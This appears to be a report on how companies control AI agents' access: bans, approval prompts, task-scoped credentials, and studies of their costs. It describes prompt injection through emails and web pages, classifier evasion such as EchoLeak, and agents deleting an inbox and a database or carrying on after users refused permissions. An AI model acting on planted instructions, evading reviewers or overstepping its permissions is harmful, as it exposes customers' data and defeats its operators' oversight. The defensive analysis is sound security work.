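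| A separate agent identity | The database logs the agent and the employee as different users | CISOs told Felicis they want to see every agent and service identity |
| Exportable logs | The company can match the agent's actions with its own payment records | 49% of Okta's buyers called audit trails critical for production use |
| Administrator switches | One control cuts off its mailbox, database and payment access | The benefit Okta's buyers named most often |
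| Notice of model changes | The company can repeat its tests before a new model handles money | A draft US government contract clause set rules for managing changes |

Some of the evidence is indirect. Okta asked respondents to rank a list of benefits, and it asked about audit trails in general, not whether customers could export them. Export matters because a log that stays inside the vendor's dashboard is hard to combine with records from the mail and payment systems.

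The contract clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) describes the March draft, which would have set requirements for data use, change management and performance, and overridden the seller's own terms on AI. By June, GSA had published a softer version, which was still a proposal. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it dropped a licence to use contractors' systems for any lawful government purpose, limited what contractors would owe when a system is shut down, and gave them a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract. If a buyer as large as the US government has to compromise, a medium-sized company will probably have to accept much of the vendor's standard contract. That may explain why APRA found so few terms on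 model updates even at large banks.

Many buyers start with a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2* (2025) lets an organisation assess its own AI controls. It belongs to a wider framework with 243 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). Universities share their own questionnaire, and EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) announced a version with new and updated questions on AI. The University of Massachusetts says the form asks about data practices, security measures and "how your AI features work", and tells its vendors to keep a completed copy ready to speed up the contract.

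A vendor fills in these forms itself, so a wrong answer may go unnoticed until something breaks. A trial gives better evidence. The company could start the refund agent on a dummy order, revoke its access halfway through and see which systems still respond to it. Zeltser similarly recommends a proof of concept before relying on a product from a young company with little documentation, and adds that an early customer may get to shape what the startup builds next. In a separate guide, he advises buyers to ask what happens if another company buys the vendor and how they would move their data. Other companies have already bought more than one in ten of the AI security products in his catalogue.

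### Products that changed

Cross App Access, an open protocol that Okta promotes, is aimed at these buyers. It lets the company, rather than each employee, approve an agent's connections and set what the agent may reach. An administrator could also revoke an agent's access to every connected application from one place, provided those applications support the protocol. Central control would have helped at Vercel, where an employee apparently gave an outside AI tool "Allow All" permissions.

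Okta reports that 95% of its 150 buyers said such a protocol would make them more confident in deploying AI, but survey respondents rarely object to a security feature when agreeing commits them to nothing. Their answers about renewing important software are a little more informative. Agent controls would be a "significant requirement" for 17%, a strong positive influence for 59% and a moderate one for 22%. Okta adds these up to its headline figure of 98%, but only the 17% came close to threatening to leave. Okta also presents the first two groups, 76% in total, as supporting Cross App Access in particular, although elsewhere it says the same percentages are about agent controls in general.

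The protocol already existed when Okta ran the survey, so the survey can't show that customers' demands led to it. Cause and effect are clearer at Railway. After an agent deleted the database of one customer, PocketOS, in a public incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to the route the agent had used. The change applied to all customers.

### When a company uses a better agent less

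*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) presents an economic model in which more capable agents can be worth using less widely, because companies give them more authority. A weak agent might only draft replies to complaints. A stronger one can settle disputes and pay suppliers, but it needs access to the customer records and the bank account. If the company can't limit that access properly, a breach does more damage.

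In the model, a company chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on defence, d. Its expected profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability and μ is how ready the organisation is to benefit from it. The first term is the benefit of deployment, and the second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which rises faster as deployment increases. The fraction α / (α + d) is the chance of a breach, which grows with deployment α and shrinks with defence d. A breach costs λαθ, where λ measures how bad breaches are for this company. The last term is what the company spends on defence.

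When λθ is above 1, defence is worth paying for, and the most profitable level of deployment is

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Without security risk, the company would choose θ + μ. The difference, 2√(λθ) − 1, is the security burden for each unit of deployment. It consists of defence costing √(λθ) − 1 and a remaining expected loss of √(λθ). When λθ is 1 or less, the company buys no extra defence and the burden is λθ.

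With λ and μ both set to 2, the numbers come out like this:

| Capability (θ) | Deployment without risk | Security burden per unit | Deployment chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.83 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 4.66 | 1.34 |

These are index units, not numbers of agents. When capability rises from 1 to 2, the benefit per unit rises by 1 but the burden rises by 1.17, so the company deploys less. When capability rises from 2 to 4, the benefit rises by 2 and the burden by 1.66, so deployment recovers. Deployment stops falling and starts rising where θ equals λ. Given a choice between systems with capability 0.5 and 2, this company would keep the weaker one because its profit would be 1.13 rather than 0.50.

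The effect disappears when breaches are less costly. With λ at 0.71, deployment rises steadily, from 2.29 at a capability of 1 to 2.62 at 2. The effect also disappears if better agents don't get more authority. In this model, controls can pay for themselves by making it profitable to use more agents. A CISO could reasonably use that argument when asking the board to fund narrower permissions.

Choi derived the values of λ from average breach costs by industry, with healthcare at 2 and retail at 0.71, but says that they illustrate the model and don't estimate how much AI any industry uses. No dataset records how much authority companies give agents as the agents improve. The model also considers only one company, while real companies may adopt a risky agent because a competitor has. And it assumes that a more capable agent increases the damage from a breach but is no harder to fool. Newer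 AI models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, which would weaken the effect for that kind of attack but wouldn't help against a stolen token.

### What would show that fear changed a purchase

The best evidence that security worries change what companies buy would be a purchase that changed after a security review, with the reason recorded. Suppose customer support asks for an agent that issues refunds by itself. The security team finds that the agent would share a service account with the finance department, so the company buys a version that only drafts refunds. The first quote, a dated review and a smaller final order would show much more than the security chief's recollection a year later. Researchers would still have to rule out a budget cut in the same month as the cause.

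Vendors hold similar evidence in their records of lost sales. If customers often declined to buy because an agent had no identity of its own, and sales recovered after the vendor added one, fear probably influenced their decisions. Vendors seldom publish these records, and salespeople may prefer to blame a lost sale on security rather than price.

Researchers could use an incident such as the Vercel breach as a rough experiment. They could compare companies that had used the same AI tool as Vercel with similar companies that hadn't, and see whether the first group bought more controls on outside connections. Existing budget figures show little sign of such an effect. In the IANS survey, only 3% of CISOs with growing budgets cited a major breach in their industry as a reason for the growth, while 48% cited increased business or operational risk. That broader category could include risks from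 agents, but it could equally include unrelated ones, such as those of opening a new factory.

Another test comes from Choi's model, which predicts that when a more capable AI system comes out, companies that would lose most from a breach will expand their use of AI less than others, or even reduce it. The difference should be smaller where access controls are strong. If both groups expanded at the same rate, it would be hard to argue that worries about access were driving the decision. For now, the easiest check would be for a16z to survey the same 100 CISOs again by October 2027 and count how many of the 45 who planned to buy or upgrade controls for their agents have an invoice for the purchase.

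## What companies forbid, permit and require

A company that has bought an agent, or discovered one on an employee's laptop, has to decide what the agent may do. Company rules range from a complete ban to free action within set limits. For an agent that handles customer complaints, the range looks roughly like this:

| Rule | What the agent may do | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
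| Ban | Nothing | Employees use an agent anyway, on their own computers |
| Test environment only | Answer invented complaints | Real complaints contain problems that the invented ones didn't |
| Reading without writing | Look up an order and tell the employee what happened | It shows her data she shouldn't see |
| Action with approval | Prepare a refund that an employee releases | She approves a bad refund without checking it |
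| Free action within limits | Pay refunds below 50 dollars, up to a daily total | It makes many small mistakes that all fit the limits |

Several of these rules can apply to one agent. A support agent, for example, might look up orders freely, need approval before sending a reply, and have no access to payroll.

### Bans on OpenClaw

The best-documented bans are on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. It became popular in early 2026, gaining 250,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub in 60 days, according to Sergey (2026) in *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*.

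In January, Jason Grad warned the 20 employees of his tech startup to keep the AI agent OpenClaw "off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts", according to a WIRED article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. The account restriction probably matters more than the hardware one, because an agent on a private laptop can still delete work email if an employee connects it to her work mailbox.

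Another company, Valere, banned OpenClaw within hours of an employee sharing it on Slack, according to *OpenClaw Got Banned. Here Is Why That Should Worry You*, a post by grith, a firm that was preparing to launch a security product for coding agents. The OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) reports that three big South Korean firms, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, also banned it. In China, government agencies and state-owned companies warned employees against installing it on office devices, Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*.

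Later accounts seem to have overstated Meta's ban on OpenClaw. WIRED reported that one Meta executive had warned his team that they could lose their jobs if they put OpenClaw on their usual work laptops. According to grith's post, Meta gave that warning to its employees. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), a summary written by an AI system, lists Meta among the companies that banned the tool, and Sergey says Meta banned it from corporate networks. Meta may also have had a wider rule, but an executive's warning to one team doesn't establish that.

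All these reports date from the first months of 2026, and none shows whether the bans still apply. Companies have little reason to announce that they have lifted a ban. The products the bans cover have also changed. Palazzolo reports that Nvidia and several startups were working on safer versions for companies. The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings* describes cloud providers selling access to OpenClaw while the research firm Gartner was calling it an "unacceptable cybersecurity risk". A ban from February may therefore now forbid something that the company's own cloud provider offers.

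### Gartner's advice on AI browsers

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and fill in forms on sites where the user has already logged in. In December 2025, Gartner advised companies to block these browsers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, including prompt injection, stolen credentials and expensive mistaken purchases. Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their cybersecurity training.

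Gartner's advice to block AI browsers "for the foreseeable future" was less absolute than headlines made it sound. According to Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future*, a company can first assess the AI service that receives the pages employees view in the browser. If it accepts the risk, it should warn employees not to have highly sensitive data open while they use the browser. Otherwise, it should stop them from installing the browser.

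It is unclear whether Gartner still advises companies to block AI browsers. The advice had no end date, and the block was to last until companies could manage the risks. One reason for it is now weaker, because newer models resist prompt injection much better. But a browser that ignores instructions planted in a web page can still buy the wrong thing, and it still sends the contents of open pages to an outside service. A company that blocked AI browsers a year ago has good reason to reassess the risks, though it may well reach the same conclusion.

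### Whether blocking drives use out of sight

In Okta's survey of 306 security executives, 35% said they mostly block access when they detect shadow AI (AI tools that nobody approved), and 29% said they bring the tool under governance and control its access. Chance could produce a gap of roughly 9 points in a random sample of this size, so the 6-point difference doesn't establish that blocking is more common.

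Okta argues that blocking alone "drives usage further underground". An employee who can't use an agent on her work laptop may forward customers' complaints to a private account and have her own agent answer them. The company then has no log of what the agent read and no credential to revoke. OpenAI similarly warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools.

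But Okta presents no evidence that this happens. It found that 68% of respondents see at least some unsanctioned AI use, but it doesn't compare companies that block tools with companies that don't. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, since a company may have started blocking tools because it had a lot of shadow AI. A better test would be to survey staff anonymously before and after a block, and to include questions about private devices. Okta sells a product for controlling agents, and Sergey, who also argues against a ban, writes for a security vendor.

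A block can also be worthwhile even if some employees keep using the agent in secret. Suppose 100 employees use an unapproved agent, and a block makes 80 of them stop while 20 move to their own computers. The company would end up worse off only if those 20 became, on average, more than five times as risky as before. They could, since nobody can see or stop what they do there, but it isn't obvious that they would.

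Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) makes a different objection, that companies banning AI browsers are trying to police a technology that "has already infiltrated every corner of the enterprise". This is a fair criticism of a company that blocks one kind of product and thinks it has dealt with agents. It is less convincing as an argument for allowing AI browsers, because they are no safer when a company already has other agents.

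Blocking connections to company data works better than blocking software alone. If the company's mail service doesn't issue tokens to unapproved applications, an employee can't connect her mailbox to an agent, even at home. She could still copy messages by hand, but that exposes a few messages rather than the whole mailbox.

A ban is most reasonable when a tool can do serious harm and the company can neither limit nor stop it. OpenClaw was such a tool in early 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it began mass-deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI safety. She couldn't stop it from her phone and wrote, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". Many users had also left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet, and the OECD reports that a flaw let people bypass its login check.

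Grad called the tool "currently unvetted", which also suggests that a ban should end if the tool passes vetting. Employees have a reason to wait if the company sets a date for vetting and says what the tool must show to be approved. A ban is harder to defend when it remains only because nobody has looked at the tool again, particularly if staff have no approved alternative.

### Rules between a ban and free use

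The next strictest rule allows an agent only in a test environment. Dubrink bought a separate machine for OpenClaw and kept it disconnected from company systems, according to grith. This lets employees learn what the agent can do and how it fails, and if it deletes everything, the company loses only test data. They learn less about how the agent would behave among real customers' messages.

Few companies publish detailed rules on read-only access for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In customer support, for example, one agent could look up an order and another, with a different credential, could change it. An agent with read-only access can still cause harm if it has a way to send out what it reads.

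OpenAI's guide gives an example of action with approval, in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent can read the code, run company-approved tests and propose a change, but it can't merge that change into the product. If the project contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test, the agent may propose both changes, but the project's rules block unsafe changes before they reach production.

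The national agencies add that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent that has misunderstood its task or been misled by planted text could also decide that its actions don't need approval. The agencies suggest requiring approval for system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

The loosest of the five rules lets an agent act freely inside a boundary. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, describes agents that work in isolated environments, with network access off by default and file edits restricted to the current project, where they can change anything. Amazon Web Services recommends systems that automatically reduce an agent's autonomy when they detect a security problem.

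### Inventories, owners and reviews

A company has to know that an agent exists before it can control what the agent does. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory that records each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The inventory covers pilots as well as finished deployments, which is sensible because abandoned pilots often keep their credentials.

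The national agencies recommend that companies enforce the inventory by keeping a registry of trusted agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Suppose the registry lists 40 agents but the login system shows 46 with working credentials. The six unlisted agents would lose access until somebody claimed them, whereas they would keep it if the inventory were only a spreadsheet. Even an enforced registry misses an agent that uses an employee's login, because the login system identifies only the employee.

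Each agent needs a named owner who can explain why it still needs its access and who approves changes to it. A department's name isn't enough, because the security team may need an answer at two in the morning. If the owner leaves the company, someone else has to take over the agent or switch it off. The owner's role is administrative, and they aren't necessarily legally accountable for damage the agent causes.

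OpenAI advises that before launching an agent, companies write down how it could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which of its actions need approval. OpenAI says they should then test the agent by putting malicious instructions in the material it reads, and check that the security team can stop it.

An approval can go out of date. In a hypothetical case from the national agencies, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents begin to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Connectors can also gain functions after approval, and OpenAI advises keeping a new function switched off until the right person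 has reviewed it.

An agent also needs a review when its model changes, even if its permissions stay the same. Yang and colleagues found that models differ widely in how readily they pick unnecessarily powerful tools, so replacing one with another could change an agent's behaviour a great deal. OpenAI's checklist calls for a review when an agent gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments, but it doesn't list a new model, which is surprising because OpenAI regularly releases them. IT leaders interviewed by Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, want companies to test agents again when the model changes.

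### One assistant goes through the policy

Suppose customer support applies to use an assistant that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. The head of customer support signs as its owner, and the assistant gets an entry in the inventory. The department would like it to do a few other things as well, so the security team decides on each request separately:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
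| Read the case an employee has open and that customer's record | Approved | The reply depends on them, and the credential opens no other record |
| Search other customers' cases for similar problems | Refused | A planted instruction could bring their details into the reply |
| Search the company's public help pages | Approved | Anyone can already read them |
| Draft a reply | Approved | The employee can discard it |
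| Send the reply | Human approval | Nobody can reliably take back a sent email |
| Correct a delivery address | Human approval | Customers often need this, but a thief could use it to redirect parcels |
| Issue a refund | Refused | Drafting replies doesn't require access to payments |
| Load images and links from customers' emails | Refused | They could carry data out of the company |

The mail system and the customer database enforce the two approvals, so the assistant can't skip them. OpenAI advises showing the approver an action's effect and destination. Here, the employee sees the full reply and its recipient before she sends it, and the old and new addresses before she changes a record.

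The first approval is the most debatable, because customers' cases contain names, addresses and sometimes much more, and the national agencies advise against using agents for sensitive tasks. A hospital might reasonably refuse, but this company accepts the risk because the assistant can read only one customer's data at a time and can't send it out by itself.

Before launch, the security team hides a harmless instruction to fetch another customer's record in a dummy complaint, and checks that the database blocks the request. The team also revokes the assistant's access halfway through a draft. Five employees then use the assistant for a month before anyone else does.

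Two months later, the department asks to let the assistant answer "where is my parcel?" without an employee. The change would give the assistant more autonomy, so it needs a new review. The security team won't let the assistant write and send its own emails, but will let it pick out the order number. Ordinary software then puts the delivery status into a fixed message and sends it to the email address already on record, up to 200 times a day. A planted instruction might still make the assistant pick the wrong order, but the message would go to the customer who placed that order, not to the attacker.

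In the fourth month, the vendor replaces the model. The company suspends the automatic messages until the assistant passes the launch tests again, and employees keep using it for drafts.

When a task is blocked, OpenAI recommends telling people which limit blocked it and what evidence would justify an exception. If the support team asks to search old cases and is told only "no", someone may start pasting them into a chatbot. The security team could instead offer a collection of past answers with customers' details removed.

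### The guidance behind the rules

Companies can borrow most of these rules from published guidance. OWASP released its list of ten risks for agents in December 2025:

1. hijacking of the agent's goal
2. misuse of tools
3. abuse of identities and privileges
4. compromised suppliers and components
5. unexpected execution of code
6. poisoned memory or context
7. insecure communication between agents
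8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

The third risk supports the rule against borrowed logins because it covers agents that "reuse, escalate, or leak inherited credentials", according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that the ten problems they list "are not theoretical risks". They name an example for only six of them, and one of those, EchoLeak, was a flaw researchers found before any known attack. The list is a good guide to what a company should test, but it doesn't show how often each problem occurs.

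OWASP also recommends "least agency", which Aikido, a security vendor, summarises as granting only the autonomy a task needs. This differs from least privilege because the support assistant can have permission to send email, which its job requires, without being free to decide when to send it.

The national agencies' advice, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is more cautious about whether to use an agent at all. The agencies suggest that companies consider other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. NIST has started an initiative on standards for agents, but its concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation contains questions for industry and no requirements.

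After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries contributed to ten principles for managing agents. The first is least privilege, in a stricter form than most companies practise. An agent's access should fit its current task and change as the task changes, and any increase should need explicit authorisation. The contributors found wide agreement on this among government frameworks, including Singapore's and China's, but noted that least privilege for agents isn't yet an enforceable regulation.

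| Guidance | Main point | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP's list | Test for ten kinds of risk | Voluntary |
| NIST's concept paper | Asks how to identify and authorise agents | Sets no requirements |
| National agencies' advice | Low-risk tasks, a registry and human approval | Recommendations |
| Principles from the Singapore meeting | Access that changes with the task | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs for high-risk AI systems | Binding law for the systems it covers |
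| OpenAI's checklist | Owners, limits and reviews for each agent | A vendor's advice to customers |

The EU rule probably wouldn't apply to the support assistant, because drafting replies to complaints isn't normally a high-risk use under the Act. Voluntary guidance can still become an obligation if a customer writes it into a contract.

OpenAI's August 2026 checklist is the most practical of these documents for a CISO who has already decided to use agents. Its seven items cover the inventory, each agent's likely impact, the conditions for expanding its access, task-scoped authority, testing, fresh reviews and plans for stopping it. Much of this matches the national agencies' advice. But OpenAI sells agents, and its checklist is for deciding "which agents are ready for production or broader deployment". It leaves out the agencies' question of whether the company could simplify the task or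 do without it.

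## Do limits on agents work, and what do they cost?

A company that wants to stop its support agent from refunding more than 50 dollars can write the limit into the agent's instructions, have an employee approve each refund, or set the payment system to reject larger ones. Only the payment system limit still works when both the agent and the employee make a mistake, but it takes the most effort to set up and also blocks some legitimate refunds.

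### Guardrails inside the agent

A guardrail is an instruction or filter meant to keep the agent's behaviour within bounds. If planted text in a customer's email leads the model to treat the 50-dollar limit as suspended, or if the model misreads 500 as 50, nothing outside the model checks the amount.

A filter is often a second model that reviews each proposed action. It can catch mistakes the first model misses, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* notes that attackers who adapt to such filters can get past them. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier this way. The paper also found that the AI reviewers in five commercial agents, examined in May and June 2026, gave users little transparency or control, so a security chief can't easily predict what such a reviewer will let through.

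Guardrails are still worth having because they reduce how often an agent tries something harmful. Written rules greatly reduced bad behaviour in the tests by Anthropic and by Yang and colleagues, though they didn't eliminate it. Guardrails also cover cases that are hard to express as permissions. A payment system can't easily check whether a subscription renewal is part of the task, but an agent with the right instruction might stop and ask.

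Pluto Security suggests giving every agent the company's values in plain language, which it calls "morals". One coding agent with such instructions declined to loosen a rule on approving changes and referred the developer to the security team. Zorz reports that Pluto has not yet published statistics on how well this works, and that each example relies on the reason the agent gave.

Instructions take almost no effort to write, but the danger is that a company will treat them as a substitute for an enforced limit. OpenAI accepts that a review model can flag ambiguous actions, but warns companies not to rely on advisory checks alone for actions that must never go through automatically.

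### How people answer permission requests

An approval prompt asks a person to confirm an action before the agent carries it out. That person usually knows the purpose of the task, which no filter can determine with certainty. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how software practitioners handle these prompts. It draws on interviews with 18 people between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

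In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. In answer to another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 22% said this but did not say they read requests carefully.

Respondents adjust to the risk. About 77% said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. That is sensible for an agent working on its own, but less so for one that can also send email, because it could leak what it reads. 61.7% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data.

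A refusal may also achieve less than the person intended. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Someone who stops an agent from reading a password file may also want it to avoid anything that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users refuse either a single action or the whole approach.

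The respondents were volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they described their own habits. A third admitted becoming less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. They were also software practitioners, who should be better than most employees at judging what a command will do, so a support employee would probably do no better with the same prompts.

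### Approval fatigue

One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. Taken literally, that would be 2,880 clicks in an eight-hour day, but far fewer would still be a burden. Suppose a support employee uses an agent on 40 complaints a day, and each complaint takes five actions. If she had to approve every action and needed 15 seconds to read each prompt properly, she would spend 50 minutes a day reading prompts.

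| When the agent must ask | Prompts per day | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before every action | 200 | 50 minutes |
| Before sending a reply or paying a refund | 80 | 20 minutes |
| Before refunds above 50 dollars, in one complaint out of ten | 4 | 1 minute |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the employee in the first row will see an average of one per working week, and she will probably have stopped reading by then. In the last row, she could spend five minutes on each refund she checks and still need only 20 minutes a day. But nobody checks small refunds and replies in that case, so the company would need some other limit on them.

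Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% user approval rate for prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. They also describe stronger evidence from an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

Yan also let some participants write rules in advance. Those rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still got the prompts that the rules could have replaced.

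Some users switch the prompts off. Pluto found at least one session with prompts off in 94% of organisations where at least 1,000 agent sessions a month report a permission setting. Pluto's research director told Zorz that this isn't a share of users. It isn't a share of sessions either. If three in every 1,000 sessions ran without prompts, at random, about 95% of organisations with 1,000 sessions would have at least one. Some of these sessions may also have run in isolated test environments, where an agent can do little damage.

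### From a task to a credential that expires

An allow-list specifies which systems and data an agent may use and which actions it may take, and software outside the agent blocks everything else. The block doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it works even if an attacker has taken control of the agent. But a fixed list has to cover every task the agent might get, so during any one task the agent still has many of the same unneeded permissions that a role would give it.

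Companies can narrow the list by issuing short-lived credentials for each task. OpenAI's guide describes the general method. For the broken kettle, it could work like this:

1. The support employee asks the agent to prepare a refund for one order. The company's login system issues a task token, which ties the work to her, to this copy of the agent and to this purpose.
2. A policy service decides what the task needs, which is one message, one customer record, one charge and one draft refund.
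3. The model requests the customer record. The harness exchanges the task token for a credential that can only read that record and expires after five minutes. The model never sees the credential, so planted text can't trick it into revealing it.
4. The customer's message contains a hidden instruction to look up other customers. The model requests the search, and the credential service refuses because the search isn't part of the task.
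5. The agent prepares the refund, and the employee releases it under her own login.
6. The task ends and the remaining credentials expire. A thief who finds one in a log the next day can't use it.

The search in the fourth step would have succeeded with a shared service-account key. Surapani and colleagues argue for this kind of check on every tool call, because a broad credential granted at the start lets all the later calls through.

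The method works only with systems that accept such narrow credentials. Stripe's restricted keys, for example, limit which kinds of request an agent can make but not which customers the requests can involve. The company would have to put a gateway in front of the payment system to check the order number. That gateway would hold the broad key, so the company would have to protect the gateway well.

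### A test of permissions set by task

The second step is the hardest because it requires working out from a sentence what the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tests whether software can do it. Noyan, who had earlier created 600 requests for an invented company, trained a small language model on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. For each request, the model predicted which of 15 permissions the task needed. The full system then granted each predicted permission only if the department's role allowed it.

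Noyan gave each permission 1 to 3 points for risk, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points. The test measured how much of that exposure each limit removed and how many tasks lost a permission they needed.

| Limit | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department role | 27.9% | 2% |
| Predicted task needs | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

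The 84.4% reduction is relative to an agent with every permission, which makes it look larger than it would at the many companies that already limit agents by role. Predicting what the task needs removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under role limits.

However, 23 of the 100 legitimate tasks would have failed or needed an exception. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 31%. No setting met both conditions that Noyan had set before the test for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and on average at least 90% of granted permissions should be necessary.

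In a direct comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model. But it granted at least one unneeded permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

The test involved no working agent and no attacks, so it measured how many permissions the system withheld rather than how many harmful actions it blocked. The small model was tested on the same six departments it had learned from, and might do worse with a new one. One strength of the design is that the system sets permissions before the agent reads any outside text. But if an employee pastes a stranger's email into her request, text planted in the email could lead the system to grant too many permissions.

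### Making privilege something the agent plans with

Permissions set at the start don't suit tasks whose needs change, such as fixing a fault. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" for these tasks. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum its owner has set. Each loan uses some of a budget that refills slowly. The agent sees in advance how much of the budget each option would use, so it can choose one that uses less or return a permission early.

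The price per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

with one term for each borrowed permission. The weight w reflects a permission's power, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on Meta's three risky properties, which are untrusted text, private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. With one of these in the session s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses any permission that would add the third, whatever the agent's budget.

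In one example, a coding agent has read public comments and must fix a fault in a public project. Reading the code costs 1.5 a minute. Reading and writing together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 a minute, because writing to a public project adds a second risky property. An agent that borrows both for 20 minutes pays 240. An agent that reads for six minutes and then borrows write access for another six pays 93, including a small surcharge for the second request, and holds write access for less than a third as long.

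Later in the example, an attacker plants instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private projects before the price becomes too high, and the system refuses to let it publish anything. The owner receives one request covering 22 more projects, instead of 22 separate prompts, and should find it odd from an agent that was only summarising comments.

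Nobody has tested the idea with real agents. Parkinson and colleagues chose their numbers as illustrations, and they acknowledge that agents may ignore the prices or save budget by leaving work unfinished. They suggest repeating Yang and colleagues' test with visible prices, once with an enforced budget and once without. If prices alone made agents choose weaker tools, companies could adopt pricing cheaply.

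The budget also limits exposure rather than harm. The agent in the example still read private code from eight projects, and a leak can take seconds, so irreversible actions still need a ban or case-by-case approval.

### What outside limits can't stop

An outside limit can't prevent an agent from misusing a permission its task needs. In Noyan's test, tasks kept an average of 4.85 points of exposure after both limits, of which only 0.53 came from unnecessary permissions. The rest, about 89%, came from permissions the tasks needed, which even a perfect prediction of each task's needs would leave in place.

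The refund agent needs to prepare refunds, so a fraudster who claims that a kettle arrived broken may get his money back. A narrower credential won't prevent this, because it must still let the agent prepare refunds. The company can limit the damage with rules in the payment system, such as a daily cap or a requirement that refunds go to the card used for the purchase.

The other gap is that permitted actions can do harm in combination, such as reading a database and then emailing an outsider. An agent can also copy a database by looking up 10,000 customers one at a time, even though each lookup is routine. Surapani and colleagues name limiting such combined effects as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling agents' access.

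Noyan tested three rules that each removed one permission from a dangerous pair, such as reading a database and sending web requests. When the small model had already narrowed the permissions, the rules had nothing left to remove. Without the small model, the rules cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, but they blocked 6% of engineering tasks, 22% of security tasks and 31% of data analysis tasks.

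Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair. The rules blocked them anyway because the department's role included both. Noyan recommends instead a rule that applies only when an agent has used one permission and tries to use the other, but hasn't tested it.

### Refused work, delay and upkeep

*CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security leaders struggling to keep over-privileged agents from causing harm. As the title suggests, they complain that tight limits can destroy the agents' value. CyberArk's *Illusion of control* argues that requiring human approval for everything important removes most of an agent's business value. CyberArk sells access controls, so it benefits if companies look for an alternative to approvals, but the approval count above lends its argument some support.

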